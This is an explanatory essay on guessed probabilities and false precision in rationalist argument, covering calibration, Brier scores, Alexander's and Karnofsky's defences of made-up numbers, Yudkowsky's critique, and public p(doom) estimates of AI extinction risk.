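# Made-Up Numbers and False Precision in Rationalist Argument

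## What a guessed probability is and why rationalists state them

A guessed probability, or more bluntly a made-up number, is a probability that someone reaches by judgment, without a data set or tested model. Rationalists, a loose community that formed around the discussion site LessWrong, assign such numbers to events whose probability nobody can measure, such as people landing on Mars by 2050 or artificial intelligence wiping out humanity. A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom), though definitions and time spans vary from speaker to speaker.

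In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He rated the risk from existing models as low and was worried about future systems that improve themselves, as Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* noted. His figure cannot be a count of past cases, since there is no record of earlier decades with self-improving machines. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) pairs two remarks to the BBC by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, who said that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These remarks are consistent only if the 10% is something other than a measurement.

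### Frequency and degree of belief

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares two probabilities. The first is the 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. Anyone can check it by drawing a ball and putting it back a hundred times, and the number of white balls will nearly always fall between 30 and 50. The second is a 45% chance of people landing on Mars before 2050. It looks much harder to justify, because nobody can run the years to 2050 a hundred times and count the landings.

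On the frequency reading, the probability of white is the proportion of draws that come up white, and a probability with no series of trials behind it has no obvious meaning. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains the problem with single cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whether or not the coin is fair. Each election or assassination also happens only once, yet most people want to say that some were likelier than others. Richard von Mises, who gave the frequency reading its strictest form, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person. By that standard, the Mars figure is meaningless rather than merely inaccurate. But the standard is hard to accept, because von Mises defined probability over infinite sequences,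 and Hájek points out that "probability of death" would then mean nothing for a million people either.

A weaker version of the frequency reading takes the probability of a single case to be the rate among similar past cases, called the reference class. Insurers and many careful forecasters work this way, but a single case belongs to many classes, and the method doesn't specify which to use. Hájek asks how probable it is that he will live to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups. The choice of class matters far more with AI. No past invention has caused human extinction, but many species that met a more capable competitor went extinct, and the rates alone can't settle which comparison is apt.

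On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Suppose someone flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" can only describe what the speaker does not know. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses this example and connects the 50% to the speaker's willingness to bet on heads at even odds. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is called a credence. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a credence that measures how strongly he expects something, given what he knows and how he weighs it.

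The classic way to put a number on an expectation is to look at prices. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate at which they would swap a sum payable if the event happens for a fixed sum now. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if people land on Mars before 2050. Someone who thinks $45 is a fair price, whether buying or selling, has a credence of 45% in a landing. Prices also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 60% confident of a landing and 60% confident of no landing would pay $60 for a ticket on each, or $120 in all. Exactly one ticket would pay $100, so they would lose $20 whether or not anyone lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have proved that a person whose credences follow the probability rules cannot fall victim to one.

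The betting test breaks down for extinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but it is hard to see how he could have collected it if he had been right. The entry's companion page, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, explains that a betting price measures the chance that the event occurs and the prize gets paid. Someone certain that the world will end should therefore pay nothing for a bet that it will. One repair is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would ever trade at it. This saves the definition but removes what made it attractive, which was that a stranger could observe the price.

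### Calibration and the Brier score

Consistent credences are enough to avoid a Dutch book, but a person can hold them and still be certain of nonsense. Another test is needed to compare the numbers with the world, and the usual one is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone makes fifty claims at 20% and ten come true, that person is well calibrated at 20%. Calibration does rely on frequencies, but it counts how often the forecaster's claims come true, so the events can be as different as a Mars landing and a divorce.

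A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose it rains on half the days of the year. One forecaster says 50% every day and is perfectly calibrated. A second says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. Her calibration is off, since it rains on all of her 90% days, but her forecasts are more useful because people can use them to tell wet days from dry ones.

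The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, catches the difference. For each forecast, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, and square it. The score is the average of the squares, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
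| It rains tomorrow | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The incumbent wins | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| The central bank cuts rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Almost all of that score came from the election. A bolder forecaster who had said 99%, 95% and 5% would have done better on the rain and the interest rates but still finished with about 0.30, because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. In the rainfall example, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, compared with 0.01 for her rival.

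The score also gives people a reason to state their real credence. If that credence is *q* and they announce *p*, they should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen their expected score.

False precision is stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Alexander grants that someone who put the chance of a Mars landing at 45.11782% would sound like a loon. The same figure could be exactly right for a draw from an urn with enough balls in it, and counting the balls would prove it. A forecaster's evidence is a track record. It takes roughly four hundred events to distinguish a 45% rate from a 40% rate, and several hundred thousand to distinguish 45% from 45.11782%, so the last five digits are false precision for any human forecaster. The real disagreement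 starts over whether even a plain "45%" is too exact when the event is unique and the speaker has no record on anything like it.

This scoring is almost impossible to apply to p(doom). The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something observable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Anyone alive to score the forecasts in 2036 will record the outcome as 0, so a forecaster who said 10% will score 0.01 and one who said 1% will get a better score, 0.0001, whichever forecast was more reasonable in 2026.

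### Where the habit comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, largely as a home for his essays on how to reason better. The collected essays, *Rationality: A-Z*, run to more than a thousand pages. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that grew out of the same circle in 2012, began teaching these skills in workshops. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and with amateur and professional forecasters, for whom Tetlock's *Superforecasting* is a standard text.

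Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the shared outlook in *Bayesian Mindset*, published on Cold Takes. "Bayesian" here means that any belief can be expressed as a probability, with or without data to ground it. The outlook draws on a family of theorems about choice. Roughly, they show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they gave every outcome a probability and a value and then picked the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The theorems don't require anyone to write the numbers down. Karnofsky compares this to the way most people eat about the same number of calories each day without counting them. The case for stating the numbers rests on a practical bet that writing probabilities down improves them. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the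 mindset, but he acknowledges that this bet is new and calls the mindset a psychological and social technology with little evidence behind it and a thin track record.

To find a credence, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, and asks what he would pay for it and what he would sell it for. For fully self-driving cars on sale by 2030, he would not pay $80 and would not sell for $20, which puts his credence somewhere between 20% and 80%, and he takes 50% as a starting point. When two people disagree, they can compare evidence, and if that fails they can bet, or write down both numbers and look again later. For years, Alexander published a list of predictions with a probability for each. Karnofsky reports that most people begin calibration training badly overconfident and improve fairly fast. He considers the resulting change in speech, from "X is going to happen, I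 guarantee it" to "I guess X is about 70% likely", a benefit in itself. One of the most useful results for him is that he almost never rules out a possibility that someone else is arguing for, and never plans entirely around the outcome he thinks most likely.

Rationalists vary in how much they use explicit probabilities and in whether they accept the theory behind them. *Rationality: A-Z* devotes little space to how to assign probabilities, and Karnofsky notes that some rationalists almost never write any down. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant defends frequentist statistics against the community's prevailing Bayesian view and argues that some beliefs do not fit into a probability distribution. The two participants end by agreeing that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited, which is never the case for humans.

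### Stating, calculating and publishing

Arguments about made-up numbers tend to conflate stating a guess, calculating with guesses, and publishing the result to people who do not share the habit. A person can approve of one of these practices and object to another without contradiction.

A guessed probability is a number someone puts on a belief they already hold, for their own use or for colleagues who know how far to trust such numbers. Even among colleagues, the number can be ambiguous. Karnofsky describes "modesty probabilities", where someone finds an outcome close to impossible but says 1% or 10% anyway because they don't trust their own mind to justify a lower number. Another person may say 10% after months of study, and a reader can't tell the two estimates apart without asking how each was reached.

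A guessed probability can be used as an input to a calculation. In the simplest case there is only one guess. Karnofsky sees about a 1% chance of using $10 travel insurance to recover a $500 fare, so the insurance has an expected value of $5 and he should not buy it. His pandemic example combines several guesses. In February 2021 he put the chance of catching COVID-19 from an indoor visit with two friends at 1 in 2,000. He guessed that an infection would carry a 1 in 500 chance of losing fifty years of life, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing one year, and a 50% chance of losing two weeks. That comes to about 80 days per infection, or roughly an hour of life per visit, so he should go if he would trade an hour for the evening. The answer is usable, but it is sensitive to the guesses. If the 10% were 1%, which would have been hard to rule out at the time, the expected loss per visit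 would fall from an hour to 34 minutes, though that difference matters little here.

The same multiplication, applied to extinction, turns tiny probabilities into very large numbers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) makes the case for it by saying that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, since the world has more than eight billion people. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 10%, the answer would be about 800,000. Either way, the population figure comes from a count, but Gowers offers the 0.1% as a supposition with no particular source, and he says he does not know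 how worried to be.

When a guessed probability is published, it reaches readers who may take it for a calculated one. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that on LessWrong a 20% chance of AI killing everyone means roughly "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Most people meet probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where a well-understood procedure produced the number, and they reasonably assume that an expert speaking about their own field used one too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of a client's portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had been sincere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly calls the researchers' way of talking a "probabilistic dialect"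 in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Hubinger's post gave a credence in one sentence, without showing a calculation. A speaker can try to include the context with the number. In one wording Valentine suggests, the speaker first admits that no good models exist and that researchers disagree about the background assumptions, then gives the 20% as the number they would name if forced. Valentine thinks this works, but usually not once it is quoted out of context.

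## The case for putting numbers on vague questions

Scott Alexander set out the case for made-up numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, a 2013 essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He had just tried to work out how good life in North Korea is compared with life in the rich world, and had arrived at 37%. He wrote the essay to explain why he found the figure interesting even though he didn't think it was objectively correct.

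The essay opens with a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, which Alexander reconstructs from memory. Julia, the teacher, asks a student to suppose that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month. The student says that isn't the chance. When she asks for a better figure, the student refuses to give one, because the computer might break or might not and any number would be made up. Julia then asks an easier question, whether a sandwich you buy is probably poisoned or probably not, and the student asks which sandwich she means.

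Alexander answers the student that imperfect information is better than none. The 5% guess reflects the common knowledge that computers seldom break in any given month. Suppose the true rate is 20%, four times the guess. Alexander suggests comparing the guess with a number drawn at random between 0 and 100. On the Brier score, the 5% guess should do about 0.02 worse than the true 20%, and a random number should do 0.17 worse on average, nearly eight times as much.

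This answers the student, but few people are in the student's position. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that someone who says "it probably won't break" conveys information without giving a number. Alexander had already granted in the essay that his serious opponents have a better argument, which is that made-up numbers do no better than ordinary intuition. To answer them he needs a stronger claim. He says that people who do real arithmetic on invented numbers will very often be less wrong than people who rely on their considered opinion.

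### The mammogram problem

His main example is a standard one among rationalists, and Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* begins with it. Of the women who attend routine breast screening, 1% have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. How likely is it that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that most physicians in earlier studies said 70% to 80%.

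The right answer is easiest to see by counting. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have cancer, about 950 test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 come from women with cancer, or 7.8%. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer in one line:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The intuitive answer is about ten times too high and close to the 80% detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease hardly mattered. Alexander then imagines a doctor whose internet is down and who can't remember how common breast cancer is. He thinks she should guess and do the calculation anyway, as long as she expects her guess to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. The table shows her result for various guesses, with the other two figures correct.

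| Guessed prevalence | Error in the guess | Calculated chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times too low | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | about 3 times too low | 2.4% |
| 1% | none | 7.8% |
| 3% | 3 times too high | 20% |
| 10% | 10 times too high | 48% |
| 32% | 32 times too high | 80% |

Even if her guess at how common breast cancer is were too high or too low by a factor of three, she would still get much closer to 7.8% than intuition does. She would have to believe that a third of the women at routine screening have breast cancer for the calculation to be as far off as her intuition. But a low guess can cause a serious error even when the gap in percentage points is small. An answer of 0.8% is only seven points off, but it is nearly ten times too small, and a doctor who believed it might wrongly reassure a woman who needs more tests.

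We can use two surveys to check whether doctors' guesses are good enough for this to work. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors. Their median guess at her chance of having breast cancer before any test was 5%, but the evidence put it at 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram, their median guess was 50%, but the evidence supported 3% to 9%.

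Arithmetic would not have corrected the practitioners' estimates. On the evidence that Morgan and colleagues collected, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by between 13 and 33. Starting from the practitioners' own 5%, that gives a chance of 41% to 63%, which is about what they had guessed. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who would have done worse by calculating. Their median guess was 10% before the test and 50% after a positive result, but applying the same multipliers to 10% gives 59% to 79%. In both groups, the typical guess at prevalence was off by well over the factor of ten that Alexander allowed.

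Both surveys also included a question that gave doctors every figure they needed. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is about 2%, but the median answer in both countries was 95%. Doing the calculation would have corrected this error. It would have helped even if doctors had to guess the prevalence, since a guess ten times too high still gives only 17%. So doctors misjudge how common diseases are and also combine the figures badly, and arithmetic fixes only the second problem.

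The calculation also has to be done correctly. Binder and colleagues gave 111 medical students pocket calculators and problems like the mammogram one. The students solved only 6% of the problems written in percentages. They solved 42% when the same information came as counts of people, and 60% when the counts were arranged in a tree diagram. Anyone who follows Alexander's advice would probably do better to work with counts, such as a group of 10,000 women, than with percentages.

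### Guessing the parts of a quantity

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested more directly whether arithmetic on guesses beats a plain guess. The researchers recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper in Oregon. Some guessed a quantity outright, such as the number of bushels of wheat the world produces in a year. Others guessed several components that multiply together to give that quantity. The error is the factor by which the typical guess was too high or too low, so 1.0 would be perfect.

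| Quantity | Error of direct guess | Error of guess from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US auto accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
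| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Working from parts improved the estimates for five of the first six quantities, which all run into the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the last four, which are all below 5,000. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large for a method that uses no outside data.

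They attribute this to people having little feeling for very large numbers. They give an embarrassing example from a 1975 paper that Armstrong co-wrote, which reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards with the name of a chewing gum on them. The true number was 66.5 million. Nobody caught the misprint in proofreading, and other researchers cited the larger figure without questioning it.

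The failures happened because multiplication compounds errors that run in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Breaking a problem up therefore helps only if the parts are easier to guess than the whole. They weren't in the question about Argentine immigrants, and the typical error grew almost tenfold. This supports Alexander's claim, but only if people know more about the pieces than about the overall question, a condition he didn't state. Poor intuition about the overall question isn't enough, and for an event with no precedent it can be hard to establish that people know the pieces better. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that people would also misjudge very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, but all of their extreme questions had large answers.

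### Intuition's mistakes and the value of a second opinion

Alexander recalls an experiment in which people were willing to pay about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. If every bird matters equally, the second amount should have been a hundred times the first, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Someone who makes up a value for one bird and multiplies it by the number of birds will get the ratio right, even if that value is wrong.

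One reader doubted that this favors made-up numbers. If separate groups answered about the small flock and the large one, the invented value of a bird could vary with mood as much as the donation did. The reader is right about the value. The ratio between the flocks is reliable only when the same person applies the same value to both, so the method is much better for comparing options than for deciding how much to spend in total. Another reader thought the people in the experiment might have been naming what they would give to that general sort of cause, which is sensible when appeals for help never stop.

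In his other example, Alexander says everyone has met people who approve of a war under a Republican president and are horrified by it under a Democratic one, even when it is the same war continued by the next administration. He thinks this would be harder if they had to put a number on the suffering that war causes before they knew what the question would be. He offers no study for this, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on choosing the number first, because someone who already knows which party is in power can skew a number as easily as a verbal description.

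Explicit numbers also make absurd confidence easier to catch. The journalist Dylan Matthews suggested that a person's chance of affecting the risk from AI might be only 10⁻⁶⁷. In a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander found that this was far smaller than the chance, in any given second, of being hit by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist bomb all at once while also winning the lottery twice in a row. He could not have made that comparison if Matthews had written only "vanishingly unlikely".

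In the 2013 essay, Alexander described a made-up model as a second opinion that nobody has to obey, from a process that has no common sense but doesn't share the usual human biases. Health economists already use something like this, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as some fraction of a healthy one. He was disappointed that nobody had extended the idea beyond health care. He expected the attempt to fail, but in a different way from unaided opinion, so that people could learn from the difference. They could still decide by instinct, but they would do so knowing, for example, that one option kills two thousand people and the other gives twenty people a pain about as bad as a stubbed toe.

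He also names a case where instinct does better than calculation. Suppose a cult promises an unimaginably large reward in exchange for everything you own. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny probability that the promise is true gives the offer a high expected value, so a person who trusted the calculation would accept. Rationalists call this Pascal's mugging. Most people refuse without thinking, and Alexander thinks they are right. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested, as a rule of thumb, being wary of any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below one in 10,000, because a number that small is more likely to be radically wrong.

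### Sensitivity analysis

Another reader wanted a stricter rule and wrote that anyone who makes up numbers has a responsibility to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. This matters most for decisions, because a tiny change in an input can turn a "no" into a "yes".

*Bayesian Mindset*, which Karnofsky published on Cold Takes in 2021, gives the example of someone considering a move to Portland. They estimate a 50% chance of liking it exactly as much as their present home, a 40% chance of liking it half as much, and a 10% chance of liking it five times as much. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.2 times the present home, so they move. If the 10% were 5%, with the difference added to the chance of liking both places equally, the total would fall to exactly 1.0 and the reason to move would be gone. Changing "five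 times as much" to "three times as much" would have the same effect. The decision depends on a small chance of an extreme outcome, and few people could say with confidence that that chance was 10% and not 5%.

The reader preferred to run the calculation backwards. For an extended warranty on the computer from Julia's class, that means working out how high the chance of a breakdown would have to be to justify the price, instead of guessing the chance. If the answer is 0.01% a month, the warranty is probably worth buying, and if it is 90%, it isn't. If it is 2% or 5%, most people can't tell whether the real chance is higher or lower, so they learn that their guess can't settle the matter. The reader added that the calculation may be pointless, since the manufacturer knows the breakdown rate and won't offer the warranty unless it makes a profit. A shopper can use that reasoning to decide without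 any numbers.

Alexander agreed that numbers with a sensitivity analysis are better than numbers alone, but he was inclined to share another reader's worry that people would stop using numbers altogether if they had to do one every time. He saw the purpose of the analysis as finding out whether the arbitrariness of the made-up numbers is greater than the expected error of intuition. This is a fair standard, but it can be hard to apply, because people have to know roughly how wrong their guesses might be. The middle half of the American practitioners put the chance of breast cancer before testing between 1% and 10%. If one of them had tried every value in that range, the analysis would have looked thorough but missed the true figure of 0.2% to 0.3%.

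### The arguments of 2024

Alexander returned to the subject in 2024, in the Astral Codex Ten post that compares an urn with a Mars landing. He first argues that numbers can separate probabilities that ordinary phrases lump together. Suppose a team of experts studies whether people can reach Mars by 2050, and its leader reports that this is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but Pluto would take extraordinary luck, while Andromeda would take new physics. She could invent more phrases to separate them, which everyone would then have to learn, or she could say 5%. Some people would plan differently at 5% than at 25%, though both might be called "unlikely".

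Whole-number percentages give a speaker about a hundred options instead of just "likely" and "unlikely". The extra options are useful only if the speaker can tell them apart, and Alexander cites research on the best forecasters to argue that they can. But his case holds even for a speaker who can reliably distinguish only 5%, 25% and 60%, because they can still convey more with those numbers than with "unlikely" and "likely".

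Alexander's next example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests, make money on prediction markets and sell their services to businesses. Suppose they put the chance of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%. Alexander says that their forecasts are well calibrated, that other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and that the number rises and falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who used Samotsvety's numbers would do better in the long run than one who used random numbers or added five points to each. If someone insists that 17% still isn't really the probability of impeachment, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and treat it exactly like a probability.

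This is a good reply to anyone who thinks, as von Mises did, that a probability for a single case is meaningless. It is a much weaker defense of any particular number, since the 17% is useful because of the record of the people who produced it. Alexander also gives his own shmrobabilities of 66% that people land on Mars before 2050 and 20% that AI destroys all humans before 2100. No one has a record on questions like the second, so no one can show that his 20% has the properties that made Samotsvety's 17% worth paying for. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion, since in his view a probability was never meant to show how much the speaker knows.

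The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American, draws a less sharp line between invented and genuine probabilities than the critics do. He argues that every practical use of probability involves judgment, even for a coin toss. He sometimes demonstrates this to audiences with a coin that, unknown to them, has two heads. Their initial answer of "50–50" depends on trusting him. Some probabilities are still better than others. If he claimed to be 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof, an attempt would soon show that he was a poor judge of probability.

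Alexander also answers the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says a probability is what a person has at the end of their reasoning, whether that took hundreds of hours or two seconds. To estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, a person might start with a low number based on past inventions, then raise it because AI seems more dangerous than a typical invention. The final figure depends on how they weigh such considerations.

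The complaint often comes up when someone answers a long argument by saying that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Alexander compares this to answering a long argument against global warming by saying that climatologists believe in it. Both replies let the listener know, without arguing the point, that someone well-informed has considered the matter and disagrees, and that their reasons are available to read. The replies are alike in form, but the one about climatologists carries more weight because climatologists broadly agree with one another and can point to measurements and tested models. Bengio's 20% is one expert's judgment, and a listener who wants to know how far to trust it has to read his reasons.

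### What the habit gains and costs

Karnofsky is more interested in how the habit of producing numbers affects people than in whether any single number is right. He hopes the habit will separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He quotes a US House debate about a spending bill, in which a Democrat said too many Americans were suffering and a Republican replied that the bill would garnish the wages of future generations. A listener can't tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about how much to care for people now and people later.

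Karnofsky would ask each side of a political debate to turn its slogans into predictions. "This bill is bad for America" might become "there will be a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years", and each side could then give a probability. If the probabilities matched, the remaining disagreement would have to be about values, which both sides would have to defend openly. A politician could hide an unpopular value behind an insincere forecast, but their record would suffer over time. Karnofsky says himself that this picture is idealized, and policy forecasts are harder to score than he allows. In another of his examples, the chance of unemployment falling by a point within a year is 50% if a bill passes and 20% if it doesn't. The bill will either pass or not, so we can check only one of the forecasts and can't check the difference between them, which was the reason to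 support the bill.

He reports more modest benefits from his own experience. He notices sooner when two people are talking past each other, and he loses interest faster in essays that sound profound but have no concrete implications. He says that many of his calculations were too flimsy to use. In some, though, one factor was so much larger than the rest that it settled the question, and the answer surprised him. His most obvious case was philanthropy, where such calculations made him more sympathetic to spending on animals and on the long-term future. He finds the calculations least helpful when they require a common unit for very different goods, such as a price in dollars for a human life.

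One drawback of the method is that it can neglect views people can't turn into specific predictions. Karnofsky imagines someone who has listed probabilities and values to show that an employee in their organization should have two bosses. A colleague objects that most successful organizations don't work like that, and expects something to go wrong but can't say what. The colleague therefore loses the argument, even though the usual practice may reflect a great deal of experience that no one has put into words. Someone who wants to back a talented person with no idea where it will lead loses for the same reason. Karnofsky thinks the method has sometimes led him and others to give such views too little weight.

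Assigning a probability out of modesty can also distort attention. Once someone has given a 1% chance to something they find nearly impossible, another person can argue that it would matter enormously if it happened, that going below 1% would be overconfident, and that it therefore deserves a lot of effort, although nobody has given a reason to expect it. A rule against probabilities below one in 10,000 would not prevent this version of Pascal's mugging, because 1% is well above that threshold.

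Karnofsky's last worry is that the method can make it harder to understand other people. Its enthusiasts like to ask what belief could have made someone act as they did, assuming that the person must have had some probability in mind. He thinks many effective people have no such belief and instead follow patterns of behavior that tend to turn out well. Some of them are overconfident, and an observer who insists on reconstructing their probabilities will learn nothing from them.

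## The case that the numbers add nothing or make judgment worse

Some opposition to made-up numbers comes from inside the rationalist community. Five years before Alexander's essay, LessWrong's founder argued in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that people should generally not invent probabilities without a decent basis for them. Yudkowsky believes that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning about uncertainty, but he thinks the calculations those laws require are often too hard for a human brain, and that multiplying a few invented figures is no substitute.

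### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky's example is someone running to catch a ball. In principle, a fielder could assign a probability to every spot where the ball might land, update it with each glance, and choose the muscle movements with the highest expected value, but he would drop the ball. He does better relying on his brain's own ways of handling uncertainty. If someone offered him bets on where the ball would land, his answers might be inconsistent enough to lose him money to a Dutch book. Yudkowsky accepts this because catching the ball matters more than being consistent.

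He concludes that "numbers should come from numbers". He thinks that calculating from counts or measured rates usually beats relying on a vague feeling, even when the numerical basis is weak. But someone who turns a feeling into "one in a thousand" has used no numerical procedure, and shouldn't expect such things to happen about one time in a thousand.

In 2008, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to start running near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Physicists had written papers explaining why it couldn't. At a conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the papers were wrong, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least 1 in a million, which is an expected loss of at least 6,700 lives in a world of about 6.7 billion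 people. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* (2008), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an official figure of 1 in 50 million for one of the feared mechanisms, a particle called a strangelet. The speaker's two guesses gave a risk at least fifty times larger, so anyone who accepted them could almost have ignored the physicists' figure.

Such guesses are hard to check by introspection. Few people can feel the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and "one in a thousand" is a stock phrase for anything very unlikely. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, and the expected loss anything from 670,000 lives to 67. Independent errors would sometimes cancel out, but both guesses came from the same source and could easily share a bias. If someone says "one in a thousand" for both guesses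 when the truth is one in a hundred thousand for each, the product is 10,000 times too high.

Yudkowsky would have accepted the same argument without numbers, that the papers might contain a mistake and nobody knows what would happen if they did. He thought the numbers made shaky reasoning seem authoritative. They also kept attention on one machine, when the argument applied to any physics experiment whose safety was uncertain. He would have preferred to debate a general rule against such experiments, since that would remind people of past cases and of what would be lost under a ban.

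He also complained that the numbers made it look as if a better safety paper could change the answer. He expected the speakers to say 1 in 1,000 whatever physicists published, because any paper might be wrong. If he was right, nobody could learn anything about the collider from the figure. The worry that a safety paper might be wrong is still serious, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, 2008), by the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, uses the collider to show how much it matters for catastrophic risks.

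Yudkowsky's rule would forbid a great deal, though, because most of what people think about one another, such as whether a friend will keep a promise, starts from no numbers. Avoiding numbers doesn't get rid of the guesswork either. Someone frightened of the collider has a feeling about the total risk, which may not match their feelings about its parts. If they think the papers are very unlikely to contain a mistake, and that a disaster would be very unlikely even if they did, they have reason to be less frightened, and multiplying would show them by how much. But MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments suggest that this helps only when people can judge the parts better than the whole, and probably no one can judge what a collider would do if physics were wrong in some unspecified way.

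Using numbers can also reveal contradictions, including one of Yudkowsky's own. He admits he would be more alarmed by a lottery machine with a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he doesn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" with only about one error.

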